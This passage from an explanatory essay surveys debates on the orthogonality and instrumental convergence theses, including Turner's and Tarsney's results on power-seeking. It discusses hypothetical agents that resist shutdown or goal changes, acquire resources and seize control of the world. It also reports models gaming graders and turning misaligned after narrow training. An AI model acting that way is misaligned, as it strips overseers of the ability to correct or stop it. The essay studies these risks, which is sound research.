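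This answers the charge that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence well. But it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal by which it judges everything else, and Häggström admits that this involves "a bit of circularity". His reasoning would mostly fail if there were an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to obey. Häggström is sceptical of this combination. He adds that such a morality might not protect people anyway, because it might favour replacing them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

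Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but people usually do so by appealing to other things they care about. A player who abandons a chess game to help a sick friend already cared about the friend. An agent with only one final goal has no other goal to appeal to, though an agent with many conflicting goals might change as much as people do. Their objection is therefore stronger as a doubt about which goals real machines will end up with than as an argument that a single-minded machine couldn't exist.

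### Intelligence that evolved with values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". In living things, knowledge and values developed together. A bitter taste, for example, both signals that a berry may be poisonous and makes the animal spit it out.

On this account, values also direct an organism's attention. Without them, it would face the frame problem, which is that it cannot examine every consequence that might matter. Even chess has too many lines of play to examine, and the real world has far more possibilities. Heylighen thinks an agent with one overriding utility function, and no other values to narrow its search, could not cope with them.

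He argues that language models avoid this problem by learning plausible continuations of human text, absorbing human values in the process. If a user asks for a system that maximizes paperclip production, a model won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

An agent needs some way to narrow its search, but it can get one from almost any goal. Chess programs use estimates of which positions are promising, and those estimates serve only the goal of winning. A program designed to lose could use the same kind of estimates. So the frame problem is a reason to think intelligent agents need values to guide their attention, but not that those values must be humane.

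Heylighen's argument is stronger evidence about where language models get their goals. A model that learns from human writing acquires facts and values from the same text, so its goals are not independent of how it became capable. But human writing includes the plans of villains, and narrow training on insecure code can make a model recommend crimes. Learning from people therefore does not guarantee how a model will behave.

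Bennett, who objected to separating software from its body, extends that argument in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* and claims to refute the thesis. AIXI can perform well or badly depending on its reference machine, which the paper treats as a form of body. If the same holds for all agents, intelligence is not a property of software alone. But an agent's goal can change while its body stays the same, as when a humanoid robot copies a dance and then walks to a door. The body does limit which goals an agent can pursue well. Brooks's robot, for example, could not have looked for the coldest room without a thermometer. That is a reason to restrict the thesis to goals that suit the agent's body, or to let the body vary too.

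### The cost of an unusual goal

Even if an agent with a certain goal could exist, building it might take a great deal of resources. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post summarizing another essay, argues that a fully general system requires too many resources, because more specialized systems can use patterns that recur in their tasks. Designers therefore have to trade generality against efficiency. Zheng and colleagues' proof supports this conclusion, since a system that represents every reward exactly needs at least one number for each combination of state and action.

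However, a machine built for one unusual goal doesn't have to serve every other goal, and how hard it is to build depends on the goal. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, because human values are much more complex. Feedback is also harder to get for some goals than for others. A program learning Go can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but one learning to make marriages last fifty years would have to wait decades for its first result. The formal models leave out these differences because they assume that someone has already supplied the objective.

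The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict which goals training will produce. Training develops an agent's skills and goals from the same data, so there is little reason to expect them to be unrelated. Later checkpoints of o3, for example, favored the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. Even if capability and goals are linked, more capable agents may not have better goals. Armstrong expects a particular team with particular goals in mind to build the first human-level AIs, and he regards the thesis mainly as a warning to such designers that intelligence alone won't give a machine good goals.

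### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom argues that some of a superintelligent agent's behaviour is predictable even if it could have almost any final goal, because certain instrumental goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine whose final goal is to calculate decimals of pi will produce more of them if it keeps running, gets more computers and becomes better at mathematics. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to counting sand, because it would then calculate fewer decimals. Bostrom lists survival, stable final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as goals that many different agents are likely to share.

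Each of these has exceptions. An agent that can show others its goals might adopt the goal of keeping promises so that they will trust it. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses either, as Bostrom illustrates with the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock. But if the two theses are roughly right, a machine could come into conflict with people without hating them or wanting power for its own sake, for example because it needed their electricity to calculate pi.

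### Three reward functions in four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this idea for reinforcement learning. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose a robot can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can go to the library, the garage or the garden and remain there. Its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it ends in. We draw each outcome's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, so the probability of a tie is zero.

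Each outcome then has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions and staying on for the other three-quarters. With ten places to go instead of three, staying on would be optimal for ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent. None of these reward functions has to reward survival itself. The robot stays on because the outcome with the highest reward is usually one that it can reach only by staying on.

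The rewards don't have to be independent, as long as every way of assigning the same rewards to the outcomes is equally likely. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18, which is again three-quarters.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down gets 0.5 on average, while one that can choose the best of three places gets 0.75, so staying on counts as seeking power.

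These theorems concern agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to many other decision-makers, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Even a robot that always chose its worst outcome would stay on for three-quarters of the reward functions, because shutdown is the worst outcome for only a quarter of them.

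### Where the distribution comes from

The three-quarters figure is a proportion of reward functions, not the probability that a real robot will avoid shutdown. The orthogonality thesis doesn't justify treating the proportion as a probability, because it is the claim that agents with very different goals could exist, not that each goal is equally likely.

Developers also don't choose rewards at random. Suppose each of the four rewards is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a developer then adds 0.5 to the reward for shutting down. Staying on is then optimal in only about 27 per cent of cases. Turner and colleagues recognize that their measure of power depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function rewards only being shut down, a robot that has shut down has as much power as possible by that measure.

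The proportion also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the robot can choose where to shut down, and we count shutting down in the library, the garage and the garden as three outcomes, staying on is optimal for only half of the reward functions. Jack's circular preferences disappeared when he used the same freedom to describe his options more finely.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution of utility functions. Tarsney assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, that every range of utilities is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

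Tarsney proved that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Extra money or computing power might do this by improving the agent's chances of achieving any goal.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that some definitions make the value of power a tautology. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is bound to be useful, and saying so is uninteresting. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them. Tarsney answers that even simple results can be informative, because they imply that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

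Real choices are rarely so clear, because most options make some things possible and rule out others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and get equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, which leaves a chance of one-sixth for each of the others. The best expected utility in each position depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

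| Position | Agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | Agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise the chance of one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easily satisfied agent prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while the demanding agent would rather improve its chance of the one good outcome. Predicting which position an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

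Agents with very different goals agree more when one option offers nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected utility maximizer would find this option attractive, unless it already expected a very good outcome or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of a superintelligent agent that could take control of the world than that of an agent with many powerful rivals.

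Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI agents will resemble random draws, and allows that such agents may predictably have values that disincline them to seek power. For instance, an agent strongly averse to gaining power might turn it down even when it would help the agent achieve its other goals.
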